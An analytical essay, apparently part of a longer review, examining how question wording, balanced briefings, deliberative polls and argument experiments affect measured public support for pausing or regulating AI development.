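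Second Raven concluded that what people had in mind "entirely" determined their answers, but its design can't support that because it did not randomly assign anyone to think about society. People who already disliked AI may have been more likely to bring up jobs and surveillance. The interview also came after the question, so some may have been justifying an answer they had just given. An experiment could settle this by asking half the respondents about AI's effects on their own lives and the other half about its effects on the country.

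The replication also got quite different results from the original. According to Second Raven, Ipsos had found Americans split 42% to 41% on the same statement, so disagreement in the new survey was only half as high. Something other than the statement must have differed, perhaps the answer options or the sample.

Someone answering a question about pausing "some kinds of AI development" has to decide which kinds it covers. A person who pictures a fitness tracker is considering a different policy from one who pictures a machine more intelligent than people, but a poll counts their answers together.

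### The dispute over Blue Rose Research's survey

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a set of slides from the polling firm Blue Rose Research, reported that voters saw AI as one more way for the wealthy to get ahead at their expense. The argument about wording became openly political in March 2026, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours technology-led growth, replied that the survey was a Democratic Party messaging document built on leading questions. None of the survey's questions concerns a pause, but critics could make similar objections to a pause poll.

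ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls the design of the questions the most fundamental problem and cites one about the government's priorities. Respondents were asked whether the government should help workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting" tech companies' profits, or give those companies incentives to innovate, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". The first option won by 58% to 20%, with 22% unsure. ITIF calls this a false choice because new technology can raise living standards for workers too.

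That objection is reasonable. Acquiescence can't explain the result, since people had to pick one of two statements, but the statements had very different downsides. In one, technology companies lose some profit, and in the other, Americans lose their jobs. The second option did include an argument that ITIF leaves out of its quotation, that incentives would help America outcompete the rest of the world. Blue Rose could have measured the effect of the "even if" clauses by leaving them out for a random half of its respondents. The slides report no such test, so we don't know how much of the 58% is due to those clauses.

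ITIF's charge of priming is weaker. ITIF objects that Blue Rose presented the economy as "already rigged for the elite" and then treated 64% agreement as confirmation. But the language about a rigged system and new technology comes from the summary for readers of the slides. The 64% comes from a December 2025 survey in which people chose between a statement that America is rigged for the elite and one that it is mostly fair. The questions about AI come from separate surveys in January and March 2026. The slides don't reproduce the full questionnaires, so it remains possible that earlier questions in those surveys influenced people.

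ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of burying its most balanced finding, that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% were pessimistic. It says Blue Rose led instead with the finding that 69% thought an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both findings are on the same slide, under a heading about how Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI", and neither is in the opening summary.

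That slide also has a better example of the instability ITIF complains about. When Blue Rose asked about AI's "long-term impact" on "society as a whole", 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. The share of pessimists was almost the same in both questions, but the share of optimists differed by 26 points. ITIF treats the 44% as the public's real view without explaining why the 18% should count for less.

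ITIF most harshly criticizes an advertising script with the line "within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs", a figure it says has no credible basis. Blue Rose included the script as an example from experiments that measured how much each of more than 1,000 videos raised support for Democrats. Those experiments show that the firm was looking for effective messages, as ITIF says, but they don't show that the script influenced answers to the AI questions. Neither the slides nor ITIF's article identifies who paid for the work. ITIF accepts that public anxiety about AI is real and rejects only how Blue Rose measured it.

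### Which effects apply to a pause

The largest gap the critics cite, 39 points, is between two polls that differed in many ways. The randomized comparisons produced smaller gaps, and none of them was about AI.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Randomized? | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel law, with and without "or do you oppose" | 9 | Yes | Whether the question named the opposing answer |
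| Crime, two opposite statements | 16 | Yes | Direction of the statement |
| Speeches, "forbid" and "allow" | 21 to about 25 | Yes | Verb |
| Blue Rose, two questions on optimism | 26 | None reported | Subject and perhaps answer options |
| Second Raven, personal and social effects | 31 | No | What respondents said they had considered |
| Monmouth and Rethink Priorities, more good than harm | 39 | No | Description of AI, answers, sample, method and date |

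These gaps come from changes to the description of AI, the verb, the direction of a statement or the available answers, and none of them measures the effect of an argument about AI. YouGov kept those four features the same in its three arms, so both findings could be right. An added sentence of argument may hardly affect support for a pause, while other choices by the pollster affect it considerably.

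With YouGov's bare wording, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed one. If acquiescence had raised support and lowered opposition by 8.2 points each, the amount estimated from the crime experiment, the true figures would be about 49% and 30%. Supporters would no longer be a majority, but they would still lead by about 19 points. Acquiescence would have to be more than twice as strong to erase that lead.

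The true correction is probably smaller, because the pause question named both answers. However, inflation of 40 or 50 points, as in the worst cases among conspiracy beliefs and political misperceptions, would be more than enough to reverse the result. A pollster could measure the inflation by asking a random half of respondents whether they support a six-month pause and the other half whether they support continuing development without one.

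Kalton and Schuman write that experienced analysts are wary of taking the overall percentages on opinion questions too seriously and prefer to compare groups who answered the same question. If a wording raises support equally among worried and unworried people, the difference between them stays the same. By that reasoning, Rethink Priorities' finding that people who worry about AI are more likely to favour a pause is more reliable than its estimate that 51% of Americans favour one. The reasoning sometimes fails because acquiescence varies with education, ideology and party, so a wording can inflate support more in one group than in another.

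## The view that only opinion formed after hearing both sides should count

If the wording of a question changes people's answers because they know little about the policy, a pollster can inform them before asking. An informed-opinion survey gives every respondent a briefing and arguments from both sides, then asks for a judgement. Its defenders think a government should listen to that judgement and ignore quick answers about an AI pause from people who weren't briefed.

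Supporters of this view point out that a respondent may first hear of a six-month pause when the question appears on her screen, and that she has perhaps ten seconds to answer. She hasn't considered what a halt would delay, whether laboratories abroad would join it, or how the six months would be used. Whether her answer is sincere or made up on the spot, it might change after she spends half an hour on the subject. They argue that her opinion should count only after she has heard both sides, just as jurors hear the evidence before they give a verdict.

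Many Americans are in a position like hers. The Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 US adults in the summer of 2025 for *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*. It found that 31% had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, and 35% had heard little or nothing about concerns over it. Half of independents had heard little or nothing about the concerns.

Defenders can also answer the complaint that a briefing contaminates people's real opinions. Respondents who get no briefing draw on arguments too, whichever ones they last happened to see in the news, such as those of the pause letter's signatories in early April 2023. A briefing instead supplies the arguments in a text that critics can read and dispute.

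Which opinions should count depends largely on what the poll is for. A campaign manager who wants to know how voters will react next week needs the opinions they have now, even if they have given the issue little thought. For an official deciding whether to negotiate a pause, it is more useful to know what people would want if they understood the choice.

### How the methods work

In the early 1980s, the Dutch researchers Willem Saris and Peter Neijens developed the Choice Questionnaire for a national debate on how the Netherlands should generate its electricity. It gives respondents a description of the problem and the options, along with experts' estimates of each option's likely consequences. Respondents rate each consequence as an advantage or a disadvantage and judge how large it is before they choose an option.

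In a hypothetical version about an AI pause, a respondent might give 7 points to a lower risk of accidents, minus 4 to delayed medical advances and minus 5 to lost ground against foreign laboratories. Her total is minus 2, so her ratings count against a pause. If she supports one anyway, either the list omits something she cares about or she has not used the information. An ordinary poll can't show this mismatch. The method depends heavily on the list, though, because respondents can't rate a consequence that the experts leave out.

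James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, added group discussion. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, receives a balanced briefing, and meets in small moderated groups. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views. Participants then answer the original questionnaire again. A separate control group usually answers both questionnaires without deliberating, which lets researchers subtract changes due to the news or to answering twice. The process takes many hours, so most deliberative polls have only a few hundred participants per country.

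The Program for Public Consultation (PPC), at the University of Maryland, uses a shorter process, an online survey of about 20 minutes that respondents complete without talking to anyone. They read a briefing and a proposal, then usually a series of arguments for and against it. They rate how convincing each argument is, then rate how acceptable the proposal is from 0 to 10, and finally say whether they favour or oppose it.

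### The Program for Public Consultation's surveys on AI

The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) used this format on AI twice. Its *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* covered 3,610 registered voters in February 2024, and its 2025 survey covered adults from several opt-in panels. The briefings in the two surveys were nearly identical. They explained how AI programs differ from older software, then listed benefits such as new drugs and earlier detection of tumours, followed by harms such as wrong information, bias and fake videos. They also mentioned that some experts fear highly autonomous systems could escape human control, while others think this fear is exaggerated.

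PPC explored pre-testing at greater length than any other proposal. The government or an approved third party would test any new AI program for decisions with a large effect on people, such as who gets a loan, a job or insurance cover for medical treatment. Programs that failed would not be approved for general use. Respondents read ten arguments, alternately for and against the proposal, starting with one for it.

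The first argument in favour was that AI could harm millions of people and that "the government shouldn't just react after the harm has been caused". The reply was that "these AI programs are nothing like new drugs" and that excessive caution would hurt innovation and raise prices. The table shows the share of respondents who found each argument very or somewhat convincing.

| Argument about pre-testing | 2024 | 2025 |
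|---|---|---|
| For: government should prevent harm, as it does with drugs | 86% | 83% |
| Against: it should act only on clear evidence of a problem | 51% | 60% |
| For: companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | 84% | 84% |
| Against: industry can test faster than government | 59% | 64% |
| For: a faulty program wrongly accused thousands of fraud | 87% | 84% |
| Against: existing laws already make companies liable | 56% | 62% |
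| For: health insurers used AI to reject valid claims | 87% | 82% |
| Against: companies have no interest in harming customers | 49% | 59% |
| For: many programs treat some groups worse than others | 81% | 77% |
| Against: officials could put their own bias into the tests | 66% | 69% |

In 2024, 80.5% favoured pre-testing and 19.3% opposed it. Support was 87.8% among Democrats, 75.9% among Republicans and 71.3% among independents. In 2025, 79% were in favour and 20% were opposed, but Republicans (84%) were now slightly more supportive than Democrats (81%), and support among independents was 63%. Some of these changes may come from surveying all adults instead of registered voters and from using different panels.

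Majorities found arguments on both sides convincing. In 2025, 83% accepted the first argument for pre-testing and 60% accepted the first argument against it, so at least 43% accepted both. Respondents were more likely to find the supporting arguments *very* convincing, with 33% to 47% saying so of each, compared with 19% to 25% for each opposing argument. Steven Kull, who directs PPC, concluded in a University of Maryland statement that the public is wary of regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI".

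That is a fair reading of the totals, but the ratings may not show how people reached their decisions. In 2025, Republicans found all five opposing arguments more convincing than Democrats did, yet were at least as likely to favour the proposal. Between the two surveys, ratings for every opposing argument rose by 3 to 10 points, but overall support barely changed. Independents rated every argument on both sides lower than Republicans did, and were also less likely to favour the proposal. A stronger tendency among partisans to agree with statements regardless of their content would produce this pattern, and a briefing does not correct that tendency.

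The 79% also includes some lukewarm support. Only 70% rated the proposal above 5, the point labelled "just tolerable", so at least 9 points of the 79% came from people who found it tolerable at best. The last question also had no "not sure" option. In YouGov's pause experiment, about a fifth of respondents neither supported nor opposed the policy, so PPC's percentages would look higher than YouGov's even if opinion were the same.

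Neither survey had a question about a pause. Pre-testing is a form of approval before release, but it applies to programs that make decisions about people. It would restrict the use of those programs, not the training of more powerful systems. Some other items were bans. In 2025, 80% favoured prohibiting AI-generated fakes in campaign advertisements, and 74% favoured a treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision. In 2024, 85.6% wanted to make it illegal to distribute sexual fakes of people without their consent.

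The 2024 item closest to the concerns of the open letter was an international treaty on large-scale AI, which PPC put to a random two-thirds of the sample. Member countries would have to make sure that humans could always shut such systems down, and an international agency would inspect them. Respondents read an argument for the treaty, based on the danger, and one against it, based on the threat to national sovereignty. The first convinced 85% and the second 58%. After reading both, 76.6% favoured the treaty, including 83.6% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans. Most respondents therefore still wanted strong rules after reading both sides, but they weren't deciding whether development should stop.

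### Deliberative polls on AI

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), which Fishkin directs, compared ten national samples from forums on AI held between 2023 and 2025. In all ten, more participants thought AI had a positive effect on their own lives after deliberating than before. In the United States the share rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in 2023 and from 38.2% to 47.2% in 2025. Elsewhere the increase ranged from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey.

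In the United States, opinion before deliberation changed more between the two forums than deliberation changed it at either one. Americans arriving at the 2025 forum were 11.6 points less positive than those arriving in 2023. After deliberation the gap was 7.2 points, although the lab reports it as 9.7 in its text.

The forums had fairly large control groups. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in four countries deliberated at the 2023 event, while 1,108 others served as controls. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's 2025 report of the same title covers nearly 900 participants and 1,033 controls in five more countries. But the comparison of the ten samples does not report how the control groups' answers changed, so part of each rise could reflect outside events or the repetition of the question.

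The 9-point rise is also subject to sampling error. The 2025 forum had 503 participants across the United States and India. If half were American and their answers before and after the forum had a correlation of 0.5, the rise would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

An experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, summarized in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, provides better evidence that learning about AI makes people more favourable to it. Participants who learned about specific uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of those uses, and the experiment included a control group measured before and after.

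It does not follow that deliberation lowers support for a pause, because someone can find AI useful in her own life and still want the most powerful systems halted. In Second Raven's survey, people who thought only about effects on individuals were far more positive than those who mentioned society. The deliberations also covered different policies. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants in the 2025 forum preferred to leave AI agents the low-risk tasks, but were open to medical or financial uses with safeguards such as user approval. The lab's index, *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, lists events on generative AI, agents and information integrity, but none on a pause.

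One deliberative poll did address regulation directly. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event on the proposals in Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms. The event had 202 participants and 273 controls from across the country, plus 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado. With support near 60%, the margin of error for the difference between participants and controls would be roughly 9 points in the national groups and about 18 points in the Colorado groups, so only a very large effect would stand out in Colorado.

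### Who writes the arguments

An informed-opinion survey gives great power to whoever writes the briefing. A pollster who wanted a particular answer could supply a strong argument for one side and a weak one for the other, and then present the result as the public's considered judgement, which would be harder to dismiss than the result of an ordinary loaded question.

The main safeguard at the Program for Public Consultation (PPC) is outside review. According to its *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, experts from each side check that the briefing is accurate and balanced and that the arguments are the strongest being made. The footnotes partly support this. The first argument against pre-testing draws on the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to ITIF, the think tank that attacked Blue Rose's survey. In 2024 the arguments against a federal AI agency drew on the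 Federalist Society and the Cato Institute, both sceptical of new regulators.

Even after review, the case for pre-testing was more vivid than the case against it. Supporters could point to people evicted after a false accusation of fraud and to patients whose insurers refused treatment. Opponents warned of costs, slower innovation and bureaucracy, but named no product that testing had delayed and no patient who had gone without one. The neutral description also compared pre-testing with drug testing before any argument appeared, so opponents had to begin their first argument by countering that comparison.

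A more serious omission is that none of the five arguments against pre-testing mentions China or any other foreign rival. Yet PPC notes in its summary that the White House's AI Action Plan, released shortly before the 2025 survey, opposed regulation because it would stop the United States from dominating AI. Opponents of a pause would almost certainly use the same argument. PPC's result is therefore good evidence that support for pre-testing survives the objections respondents read, but weaker evidence that it would survive those raised in Congress.

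The deliberative polls raise a similar worry about sponsors. Stanford ran the 2025 forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, several of which sell the technology under discussion. Academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing for balance, which reduces the risk of slanted facts. But the choice of topic can matter as much, and a forum on how AI agents should behave assumes that companies will build them.

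Another safeguard is to have opposing sides write the questionnaire together. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which advocates oversight of AI, did so in September 2024 with an economist who opposed SB 1047, a California bill imposing safety duties on developers of the largest models. Supporters outnumbered opponents by two and a half to one among 1,018 likely voters, according to *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. An opponent who has helped write the question can't easily blame a lopsided result on its wording. The same arrangement would suit a pause survey, provided each side could veto the other's factual claims but not its arguments.

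### The missing arm

PPC's surveys are in effect a single, very long balanced arm with no comparison group. Every respondent read the briefing and all ten arguments about pre-testing, so the surveys can't show whether the 79% is higher or lower than it would have been without them. Defenders' case for the method rests on the claim that quick answers mislead, and testing that claim requires a comparison with quick answers. This is a problem even if, as defenders might reply, the surveys were meant to measure considered opinion rather than how reading the material changes it.

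The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) came close to providing one in 2026. Its *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026) prints the AI questions used in competitive states and districts. Each question describes a proposal in a sentence or two, with no arguments and hardly any background. PPC's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) also gives results for these proposals from a national survey of 2,509 adults in February 2026, apparently with the same short wording.

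| Proposal | 2024, with briefing | 2025, with briefing | 2026, short wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-testing of decision-making AI | 80.5% | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits of AI in use | 77.4% | 78% | 74% |
| Labels on AI-generated fakes | 83.1% | 80% | 86% |
| Ban on fakes in campaign advertisements | 83.9% | 80% | 82% |
| Treaty against autonomous weapons | 80.9% | 74% | 79% |
| Treaty on large-scale AI | 76.6% | Not asked | 77% |
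| Federal agency for AI | 73.8% | Not asked | 80% |

Between 2025 and 2026, changes in support ranged from a 4-point fall to a 6-point rise, with no consistent direction. The margin of error on each is about 4 points. A 20-minute briefing seems to have produced much the same majorities on these proposals as a short question. This counts against the view that quick answers are worthless and gives some reason to trust ordinary polls.

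The comparison has two serious weaknesses. PPC did not randomly assign people to the long and short versions, and it changed the proposals as well as removing the arguments. For example, the 2025 version of the weapons treaty included inspections by a United Nations agency, which the 2026 version did not mention.

The choice of proposals is a bigger problem. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that PPC picked the 2026 questions because they had already won support from both parties in its briefed surveys. A proposal that people liked at first but rejected after hearing the arguments would not have made the list. A pause could be such a proposal, and we couldn't tell from these figures.

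A random split would solve most of this at little cost. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers*, a deliberative poll on the future of the state, used two control groups and showed the video briefing to only one of them. Comparing the control groups measures the effect of the briefing, and comparing the briefed controls with the participants measures the added effect of discussion. A pollster asking about a pause could give half the sample PPC's full treatment and the other half a bare question.

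### Whom a briefed sample represents

People who have read ten arguments about AI no longer resemble the public, most of whom have read none. A politician who relied on their judgement could find that voters disagreed. The sample may also have been unusual from the start. PPC's 2025 survey had a response rate of 7.9%, and PPC removed people who rushed through the opening, failed attention checks or gave the same answer all the way down the page. These exclusions were sensible, but they left a sample of people willing to read carefully, and weighting by age or education cannot show what the others would have concluded.

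Fishkin replies that a deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think under better conditions, not to predict what it thinks today. To spread those conditions, he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 a national "Deliberation Day" of small-group discussions before each presidential election. More recently, in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin considers whether automated moderators could make mass deliberation affordable. He also uses a one-year follow-up at the US midterm elections to study whether people who deliberate become more deliberative voters.

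The objection would be much weaker if most voters did take part in deliberation. Until then, a majority of briefed respondents for or against a pause is better used as advice about the policy than as a forecast of its popularity. Reporting the figures for briefed and unbriefed respondents side by side would serve both purposes.

### When the interview changes the opinion

Making people think about a question can change their answers even if they learn nothing new. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,243 people to five versions of a survey on immigration and tariffs for *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, a draft led from Ohio State University. Some answered only multiple-choice questions, and some also explained their answers in a text box. The rest talked to an AI interviewer before the multiple-choice questions, after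 them or instead of them. The interviewer was told to probe for reasons without asking leading questions, and it did not brief respondents on the issues.

People who had the conversation first were more favourable to letting undocumented immigrants stay legally, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57), a modest shift of about 0.18 standard deviations. Answers on tariffs did not change.

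The researchers also repeated the questions at the end of the survey. People who had answered first and then talked to the interviewer were more likely to change their answers than those with no follow-up, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. The changes leaned towards more extreme answers, but only by 0.06 and 0.05 points on average. The text box had a similar effect on immigration answers, so this slight polarization may come from explaining oneself and not from the AI, although the interval for the text box effect just included zero.

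PPC's respondents do something similar when they rate a series of arguments, and participants in a deliberative poll do far more of it. Part of any change in their views could come from having to think and take a position, whatever the briefing contains. Defenders of this view would welcome that, since they want people to think. But the immigration and tariff results suggest that the effect varies by issue, so a pollster can't assume it would raise or lower support for a pause.

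It is also unclear which changes of mind are improvements. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes an experiment in which more than 4,000 Americans discussed a policy with one of six AI models or, in the control group, discussed travel. The researchers compared the resulting changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls on the same policies, and proposed that similar changes should be reassuring about the models' influence. That test assumes that deliberative polls change opinions for the better, which someone who distrusts the polls' briefings would not accept.

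## Whether longer or stronger arguments move people more

YouGov's April 2023 test presented each side's argument in about one sentence, and support for a pause varied by no more than 4 points across the three wordings. A real campaign would give people much more than a sentence. Several later studies tested fuller arguments about AI, from a paragraph to an hour-long public event, and some included the other side's reply. Only one of these studies asked about a pause. None varied an argument's length while keeping its content the same, so we don't know what effect length has by itself.

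### How opposing arguments combine

A text can change someone's opinion by drawing attention to one consideration over another, even if it tells them nothing new. Political scientists call this framing. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) asked Americans whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. About 85% said yes when the question opened with the importance of free speech, compared with about 45% when it opened with the risk of violence.

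Other respondents, chosen at random, heard both considerations, and their answers followed their values more closely. People who generally cared more about freedom tended to allow the rally, and people who cared more about order tended to oppose it. Sniderman and Theriault found a similar result in an experiment on government spending for the poor. They concluded that one-sided frames weaken the link between people's values and their answers, and that hearing both sides restores it.

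A small model shows how this could work for a pause. Suppose a person's opinion A is a weighted sum of how she rates two consequences:

A = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂

Suppose a respondent rates fewer accidents at v₁ = +6 and delayed medicines at v₂ = −4. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the shares of her attention that each consequence gets, so they add up to 1. With equal weights, her attitude A = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ is +1, and she leans slightly towards a pause. An argument about accidents that raises w₁ to 0.8 moves A to +4. An argument about medicines that raises w₂ to 0.8 moves A to −2, so she opposes a pause. If she reads both arguments and weighs the two consequences equally again, A returns to +1, as Sniderman and Theriault would expect.

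Respondents might not weigh all arguments equally. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, pointed out that arguments in a real debate are often unequal in strength. They had one group rate arguments for and against limiting urban growth, then tested the arguments on other people. The strong arguments were preserving open space (for limits) and economic cost (against). The weak ones were building a sense of community (for) and doubts about whether voters could judge the issue (against).

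Chong and Druckman randomly assigned people to 17 versions of the debate, which differed in the arguments they included and how often they repeated them. They also ran a similar experiment about an extremist rally. Strong arguments moved opinion and weak ones mostly did not, even when repeated. Two strong arguments on opposite sides largely cancelled out, but a strong argument outweighed a weak one and sometimes had a larger effect because of the contrast. In the model, if the argument about accidents were stronger, the weights might be 0.7 and 0.3 and her opinion +3 after she has read both sides.

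The disagreement affects how to interpret a balanced poll. If Sniderman and Theriault are right, balanced wording mostly removes the pollster's influence, but if Chong and Druckman are right, a pollster can still tilt the result by pairing a strong argument with a weak one. "Strong" here means only that people find the argument persuasive, so a misleading argument can be strong.

### An AI experiment with all four arms

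*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment large enough to compare these predictions, with 11,418 respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A control group read no argument, and everyone else read a three-paragraph statement about AI and automation attributed to an invented politician.

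The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement called the future uncertain, described both sets of effects and promised both kinds of policy.

Respondents had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue, but they could go back and reread it. About 59% made no mistakes. Few people can have skipped the text entirely, so this experiment comes closer than most to measuring the effect of actually reading an argument. The questions may also have helped respondents guess what the researchers were testing.

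The table gives the control group's answers and, for each statement, the change from the control group in percentage points.

| Statement | Respondents | Politicians should intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,304 | 64% | Baseline | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2,773 | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | 2,691 | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | 2,650 | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

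The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, with a margin of error of about 2.4. Respondents read three paragraphs and took a comprehension test, yet the effect was small enough that YouGov's experiment, which used a single sentence, could easily have missed one like it. Fuller arguments evidently can move people, but an effect of this size would not turn a 57% majority into a minority, or the reverse.

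The balanced statement moved people 4.0 points from the control group, close to the 4.1 points (6.7 minus 2.6) expected from adding the separate effects of the optimistic and pessimistic statements. The two sides' effects seem to have added together, with neither weakening the other. The margin of error on this comparison is about 3.5 points, however, so the true effect could still differ moderately from the sum. The balanced statement was also a new text, not the other two joined together.

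Mentions of job losses fit simple addition less well. The separate effects add up to 9.2 points, but the balanced statement raised mentions by only 5.5 points, a shortfall that chance could just barely explain.

On the whole, these results favour Chong and Druckman. The pessimistic argument was stronger, and it still had an effect, though a smaller one, after people had read the optimistic argument. The balanced text moved opinion by about 4 points.

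This experiment also offers little support for Sniderman and Theriault's idea that debate returns people to their values. Before showing the statements, Battiston and colleagues asked respondents to describe how AI and automation were affecting jobs. The balanced and pessimistic statements increased concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic. The statements therefore weakened the influence of people's earlier views. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, since a person already worried about jobs has less room to become more worried. People may also give up a forecast about jobs more readily than a commitment to free speech.

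Respondents could choose to support an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org, or none. Both the optimistic and the balanced statements made people less willing to sign any petition. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention but made no clear difference to willingness to sign, so an argument can evidently change people's views without making them more willing to act on them. Only about 3% of the sample went on to sign a petition on the site.

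### Who has the last word

Counterarguments had a much larger effect in a set of small polls about AI catastrophe. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling in 2024, of about 570 Americans in total. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated it, and estimated the chance again.

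At first, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. If people had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split that uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. Many of those who lowered their estimates had said they found the argument fairly compelling, which puzzled the researchers until they considered the counterarguments.

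After the counterarguments were removed, estimates rose slightly on balance. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 points among people who read a real argument. The 5-point difference between the shares who raised and lowered their estimates has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the rise is uncertain.

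AI Impacts provides only weak evidence that counterarguments reverse the effect of an argument, because it compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not, and the rounds with counterarguments had very few respondents. It also measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was, not whether they supported a pause. Someone who lowers her estimate from 15% to 10% may want a pause just as much as before.

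In the main round, AI Impacts included a placebo that it introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. The placebo was just a statement that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It was third from last at raising estimates, but AI Impacts thought its results looked much like those of the real arguments overall. With about 45 people per argument, the share who raised their estimate has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so the poll had little chance of distinguishing a good argument from a poor one. But the placebo's high rating suggests that some people will call almost any text convincing if a survey presents it as an argument, so surveys that ask only how convincing an argument is may be misleading.

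People gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges, perhaps because the options "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more reasonable. They changed their answers more often with a slider, since it is hard to select the same number twice.

A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested following each counterargument with a response. A public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 came close to this. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger of superintelligent AI. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports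 matched answers from 89 people surveyed before and after the event.

The average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Both the event and AI Impacts' early polls included counterarguments, but at the event a committed advocate was on stage to answer them. That could explain why opinion moved in the opposite direction from the polls.

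The audience could also explain the result. These people had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and their estimates were already high. In AI Impacts' polls the average was 24%. About 180 people attended, so half of them are missing from the comparison, and some who disliked the talk may have left without answering again. There was no control group, and people who had just listened to Soares might have felt some pressure to agree with him, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

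People who were more familiar with the subject changed their estimates less. Those who had heard a little about it before raised their estimates by 12 points on average, those with moderate exposure by 10, and those who had heard a great deal by 3. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs, but ten people are too few to show that the arguments backfire among experts. We would expect this pattern if some respondents had already encountered the arguments before the survey (pretreatment), and it suggests that effects will shrink as arguments about AI become better known.

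### Support for a pause after a news item

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, asked Americans about a pause before and after showing them a news article or video about the danger of AI. It defined the pause more precisely than YouGov did, as a halt of at least six months to training systems more advanced than GPT-4. The results appear in *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*.

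| Should there be a pause? | Yes, before | Yes, after | Yes or maybe, before | Yes or maybe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By AI laboratories | 24% | 39% | 61% | 73% |
| By government, if laboratories don't act | 22% | 35% | 56% | 69% |

The 15-point rise in support for a pause by laboratories is nearly four times the effect of the sentence YouGov used to present supporters' views. With 300 participants, sampling error can't explain the rise. But everyone saw a news item, so the study can't separate the item's effect from any change caused by answering the same question twice. The design is also more prone to demand effects than YouGov's. Showing a control group an unrelated video would have reduced much of this problem.

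The news items may have been stronger than YouGov's sentence. After the news item, the share saying yes to a laboratory pause was highest, at 54%, among people who saw a CNN interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell or a CNBC interview with the psychologist Gary Marcus. Both men argued directly for a pause. In the Fox News survey, the share saying yes fell. People may need to hear a case for the policy and not only for the danger, but each item had only about 50 viewers, so the 54% has a margin of error of around 14 points. The numbers are also slightly inconsistent, because seven items with 50 viewers each would need 350 participants.

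The participants came from Prolific, the recruitment platform that Rethink Priorities used. One commenter on the study pointed out that Prolific's users, without weighting, are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. This may matter less than usual for opinion on a pause, since Elsey and Moss found no noticeable difference between Democrats and Republicans that month.

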